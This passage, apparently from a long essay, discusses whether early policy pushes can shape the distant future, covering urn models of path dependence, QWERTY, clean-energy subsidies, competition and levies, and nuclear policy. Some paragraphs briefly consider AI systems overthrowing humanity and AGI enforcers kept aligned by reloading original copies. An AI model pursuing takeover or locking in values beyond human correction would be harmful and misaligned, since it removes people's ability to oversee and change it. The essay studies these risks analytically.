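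That is a strong argument against a singleton, and it doesn't depend on the details of cultural drift, which are much less certain. Fertility has fallen in many countries, but Hanson's other examples, such as rising mental illness and overspending on medicine, could easily have separate causes. By "adaptive", Hanson means good at lasting and spreading, and Bostrom's mindless outsourcers would be adaptive too. Hanson replies that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else. His remedies also show how harmful rivalry can be. They include splitting the world into small, insular groups and even bringing back poverty, war and disease, and he admits that the harm would be severe.

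### When the first failure is final

Popper's reformers and Goldstein and Salib's voters learn from failures they can see, and Hanson's cultures improve because others replace the ones that fail. All these corrections come after the damage. The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911, about three decades after the company came to dominate American oil refining. The delay was tolerable because the country was still there to act. If a failure kills everyone or puts a tyrant permanently in charge, nobody will be able to vote the government out.

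Liability has the same weakness. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. It therefore has far too little reason to be careful, even if courts always reach the right verdict.

A reader discussing *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a liberal critique of Bostrom, pointed out that Bostrom makes a narrow claim about mass surveillance. He says it would be necessary if a biological weapon were so powerful that one malicious use could cause a pandemic that killed billions. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who shares Postrel's liking for dynamism, accepts that such a catastrophe would end all experimentation, but she doesn't count preventing it by massively concentrating power as success.

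This weakens the liberal case more for dangers that come without warning. Inequality, monopoly and the loss of jobs to machines would probably get worse over years, in full view of voters, but an engineered virus or a coup with AI soldiers might develop quickly or in secret.

Democracies can also act before anything has gone wrong, as when they require a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it. Schmidt argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that people who care about the long run should be liberals, but that liberalism plausibly justifies some limits on people's freedom today to protect the freedom of future people, as with climate change. Elected governments could also sign the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, without creating a permanent overseer of civilisation. But voters would have to accept the treaty's burdens based on a forecast, whereas Goldstein and Salib's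 case for democracy as a corrector of errors depends only on voters being able to tell when things are already going badly.

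## Whether a mild early push can last

An overseer can keep a tax in place for as long as it holds power, as Bostrom's singleton would. Milder steering is appealing because a government could push for a few years, stop, and leave civilisation on a better course, but this works only if the effects last after the push ends.

Many people who think about the distant future doubt that a mild early push would last. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill describes their view that the effects of what people do now "wash out" over long enough periods. They often treat extinction as the one exception, and conclude that preventing it matters far more than improving the futures in which people survive.

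Suppose a society is in either a good or a bad condition, and each century it has a 10% chance of switching to the other. An early push raises its chance of starting in the good condition from 50% to 60%. After a century, this advantage shrinks from ten percentage points to eight, and after ten centuries to about one. But if the switching stopped permanently after five centuries, an advantage of just over three points would remain. The dispute is therefore about whether important features of a civilisation ever stop changing, and how soon.

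MacAskill also thinks the exception for extinction is weaker than it looks. He puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space if all life on Earth died out at about 50%. Someone who expects a replacement civilisation to be as good as a human one should therefore value preventing extinction less, perhaps 75% less. A similar problem arises if AI systems overthrow humanity, since they would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run already believes that people can predict which of two civilisations would go better.

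### Early and late pushes in an urn

Drawing balls from an urn can be a simple example of path dependence. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. If the first ball is red, two-thirds of the balls are then red, so the next draw is more likely to be red. The red share fluctuates at first and then settles, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely.

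If $r$ of the $n$ balls are red, the expected red share after the next draw is

$$\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{r+1}{n+1}+\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)\cdot\frac{r}{n+1}=\frac{r}{n}.$$

That equals the present share, so the present share is always the best forecast of the final one. Adding an extra red ball changes the forecast permanently, by an amount that depends on how many balls are already in the urn.

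| Urn before the push | Expected final red share after adding one red ball | Chance that red ends up in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 67% | 75% |
| 10 red, 10 blue | 52.4% | 59% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 50.5% | 54% |

Without the extra ball, every figure would be 50%. Once the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, it would take fifty more red balls to match the effect of one early ball.

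The effect lasts only because earlier draws influence later ones. If a coin toss decided the colour of each new ball, the share of red balls would approach a half no matter what anyone had added before.

### Choosing between technologies

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. For example, the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway benefits more from a particular track width when more of its connecting lines use it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur concluded that when two such technologies compete, chance events can commit an economy to one that isn't necessarily better, and that it may then be hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes and subsidies.

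Suppose people choose between steam cars and petrol cars, one buyer at a time. Half of them prefer steam by 4 units and half prefer petrol by 4, and they arrive in random order. Each sale makes that kind of car worth 1 unit more to every later buyer, because manufacturers learn from it. At first, everyone buys the kind they prefer. But if petrol gets five sales ahead, even the people who prefer steam are better off with petrol, and everyone buys petrol from then on.

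Until that point, the lead goes up and down like the winnings of a gambler betting on a fair coin. It takes an average of twenty-five buyers for one side to get five sales ahead. If a subsidy produces one extra steam sale at the start, steam's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. If petrol is already fifty sales ahead, a buyer who likes steam needs a subsidy of more than 46 units to choose it, and the amount needed rises with every sale.

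An earlier version of the work, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), suggests that something like this happened to real cars. Steam might have been at least as good if engineers had developed it as fully, but petrol took a decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two temporarily better designs appeared. Arthur advises a government that clearly favours one technology to "tilt" the process at the outset. Later, a small subsidy to the loser has no effect, and a very large one drives out the winner.

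Timing matters much less when returns diminish. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first. In Arthur's model, buyers then turn to whichever technology has fallen behind, so early choices have no lasting effect on the market. An overseer who wants a brief push to last should therefore look for things whose advantages grow as they spread.

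### The dispute over the keyboard

Economists disagree about whether the QWERTY keyboard, the usual example of path dependence, was a mistake. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. The United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival typewriters that couldn't jam in the same way soon appeared, some with a more sensible layout, but within about fifteen years QWERTY was becoming the standard.

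David thinks touch typing made QWERTY the standard. Touch typing began on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s, and a typist's skill is useful only on a matching keyboard. The more typists learned QWERTY, the more employers bought it, and vice versa. Retraining typists was also expensive, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. David calls the result "the wrong system", partly because US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard would recover its cost within ten days.

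The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disagree. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) reviewed typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards, and found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later ran laboratory markets to see whether people would get stuck with an inferior product, and found no case of it. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that this danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

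In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often last, and that some look mistaken once people know more. But they doubt that markets often get stuck in mistakes that people could have recognised and avoided, because someone can usually profit by preventing them. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but B improves faster. Arthur expects everyone to choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. With a hundred expected adopters, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 units on these payments, and A's owner only 1,450.

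This is a good reply about keyboards, but it matters less for the long run. An overseer needs early choices to last, and Liebowitz and Margolis agree that they often do. Their remedy also relies on customers paying to avoid a mistake, which people who haven't been born yet can't do.

Their history of video recorders is a more serious warning. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years after launching Betamax in 1975. VHS machines arrived in 1977 with longer recording times and were outselling Betamax within months. An early lead may decide between two options that people like about equally, but it may not be enough when people like the leading option noticeably less.

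### When a temporary subsidy is enough

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues worked out when a government can stop intervening. In their model, an economy uses "clean" and "dirty" inputs, such as solar power and coal, and scientists work on whichever kind is more profitable to improve. If the two inputs can replace each other, the more advanced one is normally more profitable to improve, because it has the larger market and offers better work to build on. Dirty technology starts ahead, so without intervention all the research goes into it, and pollution eventually causes an environmental disaster.

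A subsidy for clean research draws scientists away from dirty technology. Clean technology then improves while dirty technology stands still, and once clean technology has roughly caught up, scientists prefer to work on it even without the subsidy. But dirty production may keep growing, because a better clean sector makes the whole economy richer, which may raise demand for both clean and dirty inputs.

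The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$, which measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs when relative prices change. Let $\alpha$ be the share of income spent on machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one-third, and let $A_c$ be the level of clean technology. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, then after the switch dirty production eventually grows at the same rate as

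$$A_c^{\,\alpha+(1-\alpha)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The exponent is zero or negative when $\varepsilon \ge 1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.5 here. If clean technology improves by 2% a year, the cases are as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Dirty production in the long run | What prevents disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Shrinks by about 2% a year | A temporary subsidy, if the environment is still in good enough condition |
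| 1.2 | Grows by about 0.4% a year | Permanent regulation |
| Below 1 | Grows as long as the economy does | An end to economic growth |

Acemoglu and colleagues think a temporary push would probably be enough for energy, since solar electricity can replace electricity from coal once people can store and transport it. They still recommend a carbon tax alongside the subsidy. In one of their simulations, a carbon tax used alone would initially have to be forty times higher.

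Delay makes catching up take longer because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology, and whichever kind scientists work on improves by 2% a year. If the government moves scientists to clean technology now, catching up takes 35 years. If it waits ten years, catching up takes 45, so the programme ends twenty years later. In a simulation where clean and dirty inputs are very close substitutes and the discount rate is low, Acemoglu and colleagues find that a ten-year delay is as bad as an 8.5% cut in consumption.

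A "temporary" policy can also last a very long time. In the least favourable simulation, where the inputs are harder to substitute for each other and people care less about the future, the best carbon tax keeps rising for more than 185 years.

In a variant of the model where scientists can reduce the pollution from existing machines but can't replace them with clean ones, the subsidy has to be permanent. This matters for the protective technologies that Sandbrink and colleagues sort into safety features, defences and substitutes. Support for a substitute can end once it is cheaper than the dangerous product, but a safety feature that only adds to the product's cost will probably need support, or a law, for as long as people use the product.

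There is better evidence that incentives can redirect innovation than that the change will last. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, report ample evidence that inventors respond to fuel and energy prices. But inventors who respond to a high price may lose interest when it falls. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI's demand for electricity, examines why fossil fuels remain so entrenched if policy can redirect innovation. In its model, private firms' incentives to expand and governments' choices about clean capacity can together keep an economy dependent on fossil fuels.

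### Solar power as a test

Solar power is probably the best real-world test of a push meant to be temporary. Germany, for instance, began guaranteeing solar producers high prices in 2000, when solar power was far too expensive to compete.

Sandberg reports that the price of solar modules falls 20% with each doubling of volume. At that rate, a technology that starts at ten times its rival's price needs a little over ten doublings to catch up. If a government pays the difference throughout, the subsidy per panel falls, but each doubling involves twice as many panels as the one before, so more than half of the money goes on panels sold after the seventh doubling. A government that stopped there would have spent a great deal and left solar power at about twice its rival's price. The push can end, but unlike adding one ball to an urn, it has to be large and last until the new technology is nearly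 competitive.

It is also hard to say how much of the fall in price the subsidies caused. Cheaper panels sell better, so a link between volume and price doesn't prove that volume drove the price down, and some of the fall would have come from research and cheaper materials anyway. World installations kept growing after Germany cut its payments, which suggests that the effect lasted. But China had introduced subsidies by then, so the market was still subsidised.

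### What could make effects last for millions of years

A subsidy that permanently replaced coal would still affect only one technology. MacAskill makes the larger claim that values and the distribution of power could persist for as long as civilisation does. In his view, these have kept changing partly because rulers die, can't choose their successors' values and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. New technology may remove all of these limits.

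MacAskill's main example uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well as a person. A dominant government could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution, and put it in charge of robot police and soldiers. The government could keep copies of the original AGI in many places and reload one to check that the current enforcers hadn't drifted from that goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way.

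Values could also persist through people. A ruler who never aged could stay in power indefinitely, and one who became a computer program could fill the government and army with copies of himself. Mortal rulers could design the next generation to agree with them, and they would not need to monitor people who never wanted to rebel. Individuals might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or their loyalty to a party.

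MacAskill expects fewer shocks from outside as well. Once people have invented nearly everything, new inventions will stop upsetting the balance of power, and better forecasting will prevent many disasters and blunders. A world government or a single dominant country would have no rivals to push it to change. If power stays divided, defence may become so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer anyone else. The rule for sharing out the stars, such as an auction or "finders keepers", would then affect everything that came after.

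Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's study of lock-in that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Computers can preserve information by storing several copies of each digit and using the value that most copies share. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of damage, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies about 0.001%. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy the record.

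Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that an AI system would keep its values as it learned new things. An institution could put important decisions to freshly reset copies of the system, or take a vote among systems with different experiences. If that failed, it could forbid the kinds of thinking that cause values to shift and, at the extreme, stop all progress in philosophy. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years in this way, unless it met aliens.

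An institution could allow change from sources its founders approved of, such as voting or moral argument, and resist change from all others. An overseer that wanted to keep the future open might therefore need some of the same means of control as a tyrant.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. If the variance falls by a third by 2100, an informed observer might then put the odds at 79 to 21 in favour of one of the two outcomes. The same expected fall could also come from a one-in-three chance that everything is settled by then and a two-in-three chance that nothing is. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, so he thinks an overseer could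 influence a lot besides survival.

### Doubts about permanence

These arguments establish much less about mild pushes than about total control. An AGI that commands the police and enforces a constitution is a hard constraint, and so is a population designed never to rebel. A mild push can last through such mechanisms only if it influences what they later preserve. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have had this kind of influence. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive and spread for more than two centuries, and if the country leads in building advanced AI, later institutions could make some of those values permanent.

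In the two-condition society, more than nine points of a ten-point advantage remain if history settles in thirty years, but only about one point remains if it takes a thousand. Someone who expects AGI to transform politics within decades therefore has a much better reason to try mild steering than someone who expects ordinary history to continue.

It may well continue. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that extreme stability is feasible, not that anyone will choose it. They also cite an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. This implies that immortality would do little to keep rulers in power unless something also stopped wars and coups.

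In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could remove ageing, natural disasters and most internal disorder as sources of change, but he is much less sure it could remove competition between societies. He also expects any society that hasn't locked itself in to keep getting chances to do so. If the probability of lock-in were a constant 0.1% a year, the probability of it happening within a thousand years would be 63%. But nobody knows whether the yearly probability would stay constant, and a free society might get better at resisting lock-in.

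A push could also lose its effect in a world that does become stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that most people might reach similar conclusions about what is good if they thought for long enough. In the landscape picture, every slope would then lead to the same valley, and an early tilt would change only how long the ball took to get there.

### Pushing early without knowing which way

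If early choices do last, an overseer has the most influence at the start, when it knows the least. Suppose it wants the urn to fill with the better colour, and at the start it is only 55% sure that this is red. Adding one red ball raises the expected share of the better colour by 1.7 percentage points. If it waits until the urn holds fifty of each and it is certain which is better, adding one ball raises that share by only 0.5 points. A badly informed early push can therefore have a larger expected benefit than a well-informed late one, even though it favours the worse colour 45% of the time.

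Arthur wrote in 1983 that a government can subsidise promising technologies that have fallen behind, but that their eventual returns may be hard to judge. His example was the controversy over solar subsidies. Backing solar power looks wise now, but a government that supports an unproven technology can't know whether it will succeed as solar did or become an expensive failure.

The urn also gives a way to compare a push with a ban. The overseer could remove the blue ball, after which nobody could draw blue again. Or, if it doubts its judgement, it could add one ball of each colour, which slows the urn's drift towards either extreme. Suppose a disaster means that the better colour ends up with less than a tenth of the balls.

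| What the overseer does when 55% sure of red | Expected final share of the better colour | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 10% |
| Adds a red ball | 52% | 9% |
| Adds a red ball and a blue ball | 50% | 3% |
| Removes the blue ball | 55% | 45% |

The ban has the best average result but by far the highest chance of disaster. It becomes the safest of the four only when the overseer is about 99% sure which colour is better. People can be that sure that extinction would be bad, which is a good reason to consider bans on the few things that might cause it. For questions about which values or ways of life should prevail, where nobody can be nearly so sure, the safest early push is one that keeps several options open, as MacAskill's viatopia is meant to do. Even that push makes later changes harder, because each ball added to the urn reduces the influence of the next one, including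 any that a wiser overseer might want to add.

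## Whether a bias can hold against competition

If people who ignore a charge or a subsidy multiply faster than everyone else, they will eventually make up nearly the whole population, however well the overseer chose the initial incentives. A soft constraint must therefore offset any advantage people gain by ignoring it.

### How large a levy has to be

Suppose a careful group grows by 2% a year, in both numbers and wealth, and a ruthless group grows by 3%. The ruthless group starts as 1% of the total. If $p_t$ is its share after $t$ years and $g$ is the gap between the growth rates, then

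$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{gt}.$$

The groups are equal when the right-hand side reaches 1, which takes $\ln(99)/0.01$, or about 460 years. After another 460 years, the ruthless group makes up 99% of the total.

Now suppose a government slows the ruthless group with a levy and spends the money on something that helps neither group grow.

| Levy (points of growth) | Remaining gap (points) | Years until the groups are equal | Ruthless share after 1,000 years |
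|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 460 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 920 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4,600 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0 | Never | 1% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Never | 0.007% |

A levy changes the long-run outcome only if it is larger than the gap; otherwise it just delays that outcome. A levy of 0.9 points postpones equality for longer than most civilisations have lasted, though for far less than the million years that worry people who write about lock-in.

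Without a levy, catching the ruthless group early only delays its rise. If it starts as one person in a million instead of one in a hundred, it still reaches half the total in about 1,380 years. Each tenfold cut in its starting share adds only 230 years.

The government also has to keep updating its estimate of the gap. If a new technology lets the ruthless group grow by 4% a year, a levy of 1.5 points leaves it with a half-point advantage, and its share starts to rise again.

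Bostrom would spend the proceeds of his tax on subsidies, which changes the result. Suppose the government takes 0.5% of the ruthless group's wealth each year and gives it to the careful group, which invests it. The transfer is at first tiny compared with the careful group's wealth, but it grows as the ruthless group grows. Once the two groups are equally wealthy, both grow at 2.5% a year, and the ruthless group's share stays at a half. In general, a levy of $\tau$ below the growth gap $g$ holds that share at $1 - \tau/g$, so a levy of 0.9 points would hold it at 10%. A levy too small to stop the ruthless group can therefore still cap its share, provided the careful group turns the money into growth as efficiently as the ruthless group would have.

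Even a levy above the gap won't eliminate the ruthless group if people keep joining it. Suppose one careful person in ten thousand converts each year, and the levy leaves the ruthless group at a net disadvantage of half a point. Its share $p$ then changes each year by

$$(1-p)(0.0001 - 0.005\,p),$$

which is zero when $p$ is 2%. Population geneticists use the same reasoning to explain why harmful genes persist even though selection keeps removing them. In a population of ten billion, 2% is 200 million people. Doubling the disadvantage would halve the number, but getting it down to 0.1% would take a disadvantage of ten points a year. A leaky ban has the same problem, since it too is only a large disadvantage.

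People also leave fast-growing groups. Hanson expects the Amish and similar groups to inherit a shrinking world because they have so many children. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that such a group can still shrink. If each woman has 1.2 daughters and 80% of them keep their mothers' preference for large families, the group shrinks by 4% a generation (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96) unless outsiders join. They also found that fertility had fallen in 46 of the 48 countries they examined, most of them developing countries, and in all sixteen groups into which they divided Indian women.

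An attractive way of life can therefore work like a levy that nobody has to collect, but only if children can choose to live differently from their parents. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which children inherit their parents' preferences faithfully, and large families take over unless people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small ones. Uploads that copied themselves exactly would be an extreme case of faithful inheritance, so an overseer could not count on their descendants to adopt different preferences.

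### Futures that nobody chooses

So far the levy has applied to everyone, but a country that imposed it alone would fall behind, as Bostrom warned. If two countries start with equal output, and one grows at 2% a year because it restrains itself while the other grows at 3%, the restrained country will have about 12% of their combined output after two centuries.

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Its defining feature is that the leading powers could not have decided otherwise, even if they had agreed on what they wanted, so the term can apply to a good future as well as a bad one.

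His historical example is the rise of farming. An area of farmland feeds more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity. A band that discouraged farming would only have lost its land sooner.

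Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. He doesn't see how people could avoid such a future without at least one of them. Anyone who agrees can calculate a minimum probability of it by multiplying the chances that each condition fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the minimum is 12.5%. To get the minimum below 1%, they would have to be 99% sure of a single condition or nearly 80% sure of each.

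The true probability could be higher, because having one of the conditions doesn't guarantee that people will use it well or that it will last. As Assadi notes, a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have covered only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life. The probability could also be lower, because the calculation assumes that competition always wins when nothing stops it. The evidence on fertility gives reason to doubt this, since a group with a clear advantage in births may lose its members to a way of life they like better.

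The more one believes that competition overrides deliberate choices, the less one should expect from a deliberate effort to restrain competition and prevent an evolutionary future. Assadi thinks this may make the problem harder to address than more sudden dangers. He suggests that promoting coordination may be wiser than promoting a world government, which could become a global tyranny.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

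Carlsmith's talk on whether good values can compete separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is a race that leaves all the racers worse off. For example, two countries build huge arsenals because each fears the other's, though both would rather have small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Similarly, settlers racing across space burn most of what they find to go faster, though all would prefer to go slowly and keep more. Since nobody wants these results, an agreement can in principle prevent them, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about that.

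Such agreements often fail even when everyone is rational. Assadi draws on work by the political scientist James Fearon to explain why. Rivals may not know each other's strength, and proving it can reveal military secrets. They may also be unable to guarantee that they will keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the disputed territory. But the territory would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from trying to take the rest later.

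One proposed remedy is for each country to deposit a large sum before the agreement starts and forfeit the money if it cheats. Jon Hovi and colleagues suggested this for environmental treaties, and Assadi thinks it could also work for peace treaties. Deposits are appealing for soft constraints because nobody has to collect a fine from a country unwilling to pay. But the deposit must be worth more than the country would gain by cheating, which rules out the method when cheating could win control of the world.

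Technology might help countries check on each other, but it can also help them cheat. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear inspection software that looked correct but could give false results. The software was supposed to confirm that an object was a real warhead before a country got credit for dismantling it. The winning program could approve an object containing very little nuclear material, so a country could keep its warheads and dismantle fakes.

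Carlsmith's other problem is harder because it remains even when agreements work perfectly. He starts from what AI researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do. A person who wants to create happy beings and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips both need resources first, and they can gather them in exactly the same way before using them differently. If the assumption holds, having good values doesn't make anyone grow more slowly than their rivals, at least until the race is over.

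The assumption fails for Carlsmith's locusts, which want only to grow and consume. If burning a whole galaxy would let settlers reach the next one 1% faster, neither the person nor the machine would do it, because both want to use the galaxy. The locusts would, and since nobody can bargain with them, they would be about one galaxy ahead after a hundred journeys of equal length.

More ordinary differences can also slow good people down. They may refuse to lie or steal, have to protect fragile human bodies, or stop to consider whether a plan is cruel while a rival carries it out. Each of these would count in the arithmetic as a small but lasting disadvantage.

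Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against values like the locusts'. He is frightened that an overseer would have to identify new groups that might outcompete the rest and stop them while they were still weak. He compares such an overseer to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who ask for more control usually picture their favourite version of it, but they could get a stagnant or totalitarian one. He also isn't sure that such control is possible, because selection happens at many levels at once and an overseer could hardly watch them all.

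The argument is convincing about locusts but doesn't show how much control ordinary rivalry requires. If most rivals want to use resources for something, agreements can prevent much of the waste, and a levy can offset a small difference in growth if it is larger than that difference. The need for stricter control also depends on whether latecomers can take resources from whoever reached them first. If defence in space turns out to be easy, locusts could consume only what nobody else had claimed.

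### Restraint without a world government

Countries already limit themselves in ways that seem to harm them, even though no world government makes them do it. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. These countries seem to be giving up energy and accepting more illness from pollution than they need to.

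In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), Hanson asks why competition doesn't stop countries from giving up useful technologies. If one country gives up a technology, others should be keener to adopt it. Nuclear power may be a special case, since it is close to nuclear weapons and the major powers may have pressured other countries. But he also sees countries acting alike where no such explanation applies. Nearly every country copied the American decision to put the radio spectrum under government control. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it didn't. In early 2020, health authorities around the world planned to treat the new coronavirus like earlier ones, then switched to lockdowns and masks at about the same time.

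Hanson's explanation is that elites in different countries talk to each other, reach a consensus and press their regulators to follow it. If things go badly, a regulator who tried something different gets much more blame than one who went along with everyone else. He compares this system, which has no written rules or central command, to a band of foragers who gossip about a problem until they agree, after which anyone who goes against the group loses status.

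A reader replied that regulators may adopt the same policies because those policies work, as when crash investigators everywhere learn the same lessons. That is plausible for aircraft safety. Hanson answers that many of the shared policies aren't obviously right, and that regulators sometimes all change their minds together without strong new evidence.

If Hanson is right, loss of status works as a worldwide soft constraint, and it has held for decades among rivals who could have profited by ignoring it. This is the best evidence that a bias can survive competition without a singleton. But an overseer may find the constraint hard to use. Hanson thinks elite opinion often overrules experts and blocks useful experiments, so the system can restrain the wrong things. He also observes that policy varies far more over time than between countries, so the restraint may disappear almost everywhere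 at once when elites change their minds.

Something like that has been happening to nuclear power. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) describes a 2024 conversation with a Spanish clean-energy lobbyist. She defended Spain's plan to close its reactors, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity, by pointing to Germany: "We are following them." In late November 2026, conservative parties that favour nuclear power won Spain's election decisively, though the election was mainly about other things. Italy abandoned nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but in September its Senate voted 81 to 51 to prepare for a return, according to nuclear-news' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

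Taiwan shows the competitive motive most clearly. On 28 November, its voters decided to end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that about 62% were in favour and that the ballot question referred to using nuclear power to "revitalise the economy". The opposition party behind the referendum said the island needed reliable electricity for its AI and chip industries (Wu, 2026, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*). The vote doesn't oblige the government to restart any reactor, and the cabinet still insists on safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus.

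These countries changed course before they had dwindled into insignificance, because their voters and politicians saw what they were losing through restraint, or thought they did. People look ahead and copy their rivals, so competition can end a soft constraint centuries earlier than the growth arithmetic implies.

Nuclear power may also be a poor test, since countries may have lost less by giving it up than its supporters believe. The United States is lending up to $4.4 billion to reopen three closed plants, largely to supply data centres. According to nuclear-news' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), those plants shut before their licences ran out mainly because their electricity was too expensive. The economist John Quiggin points out that more than twenty countries promised in 2023 to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, but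 that by June 2026 the promise had led to only one final decision to invest, for two reactors in Britain (*The state of nuclear power in 2026*, 2026). Some of the expense probably comes from regulation, so it is hard to say how much countries would have gained without the restrictions. The case shows that countries will bear a modest disadvantage for decades, but it is weak evidence that they would give up a technology on which their survival depended.

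### When growth slows and selection has time

Assadi gives two reasons to think that today's freedom from competitive pressure may not last. One is that people are unusually rich. If people can extract only so much wealth from fixed resources, average incomes must eventually stop rising. Population growth could then push people back towards subsistence, where they can't afford to do things that don't pay.

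Hanson calls the present period of plenty the "dreamtime". In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi contrasts this period with the life of Canadian hunters who used oracle bones to decide where to look for caribou. This apparent superstition made their movements random, so the caribou couldn't learn which places to avoid. People so close to hunger can't keep many customs that leave them with less food, whereas rich countries can ban a useful technology and still have plenty of food.

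His other reason is that technology has been changing too fast for selection to take full effect. In the growth example, a one-point advantage takes the ruthless group from 1% to only 1.6% of the total in fifty years. If a new technology then gives the advantage to the careful group, the gain disappears over the next fifty. If the advantage went to one group or the other at random every fifty years, it would typically take more than four thousand years to produce the change that a steady advantage produces in 460. Once technology stops changing, the advantage stays where it is. Assadi points out that industry transformed the farming societies that had replaced the hunter-gatherers, but that after a lasting halt in technology, there might be nothing similar to disturb the winners.

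How quickly selection acts on human customs is uncertain. Hanson's post *How Long Will Population Fall?* describes a forecast that assumes children partly inherit their parents' fertility. In that forecast, world fertility starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without inheritance. But he notes that fertility did not recover in this way during the centuries when ancient Greece and Rome declined. In *the past and future of good and evil*, he still expects market competition to correct harmful customs eventually, though perhaps only after the present civilisation has fallen and been replaced by others.

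The return to subsistence isn't certain either. The trends that Arenberg and colleagues describe suggest that even the most fertile groups might come to want fewer than two children, in which case the population could shrink while wealth per person stayed high. Bostrom's uploads are the greater worry because they could copy themselves.

Slower change would also make an overseer's job easier. Today it has to guess how large an advantage the next technology will give to people who ignore its levy. If technology settled, it could measure that advantage and adjust the levy to match. If the advantage stayed at one percentage point, a government that revised its levy every ten years would have about forty-six chances to correct it before the ruthless group made up half the total. But it would still need the other major powers to impose the levy too.

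## Whether some remaining risk can be tolerated

Residual risk is the chance of catastrophe that remains after a policy is in place. Soft constraints leave some by design. Even if every major power imposed a levy, for example, some people would pay it and carry on. Bans also leave some, because inspectors miss violations. A civilisation can live with a good deal of residual risk if it can recover from the catastrophe. Otherwise, it matters most whether the risk keeps falling.

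### How small risks add up

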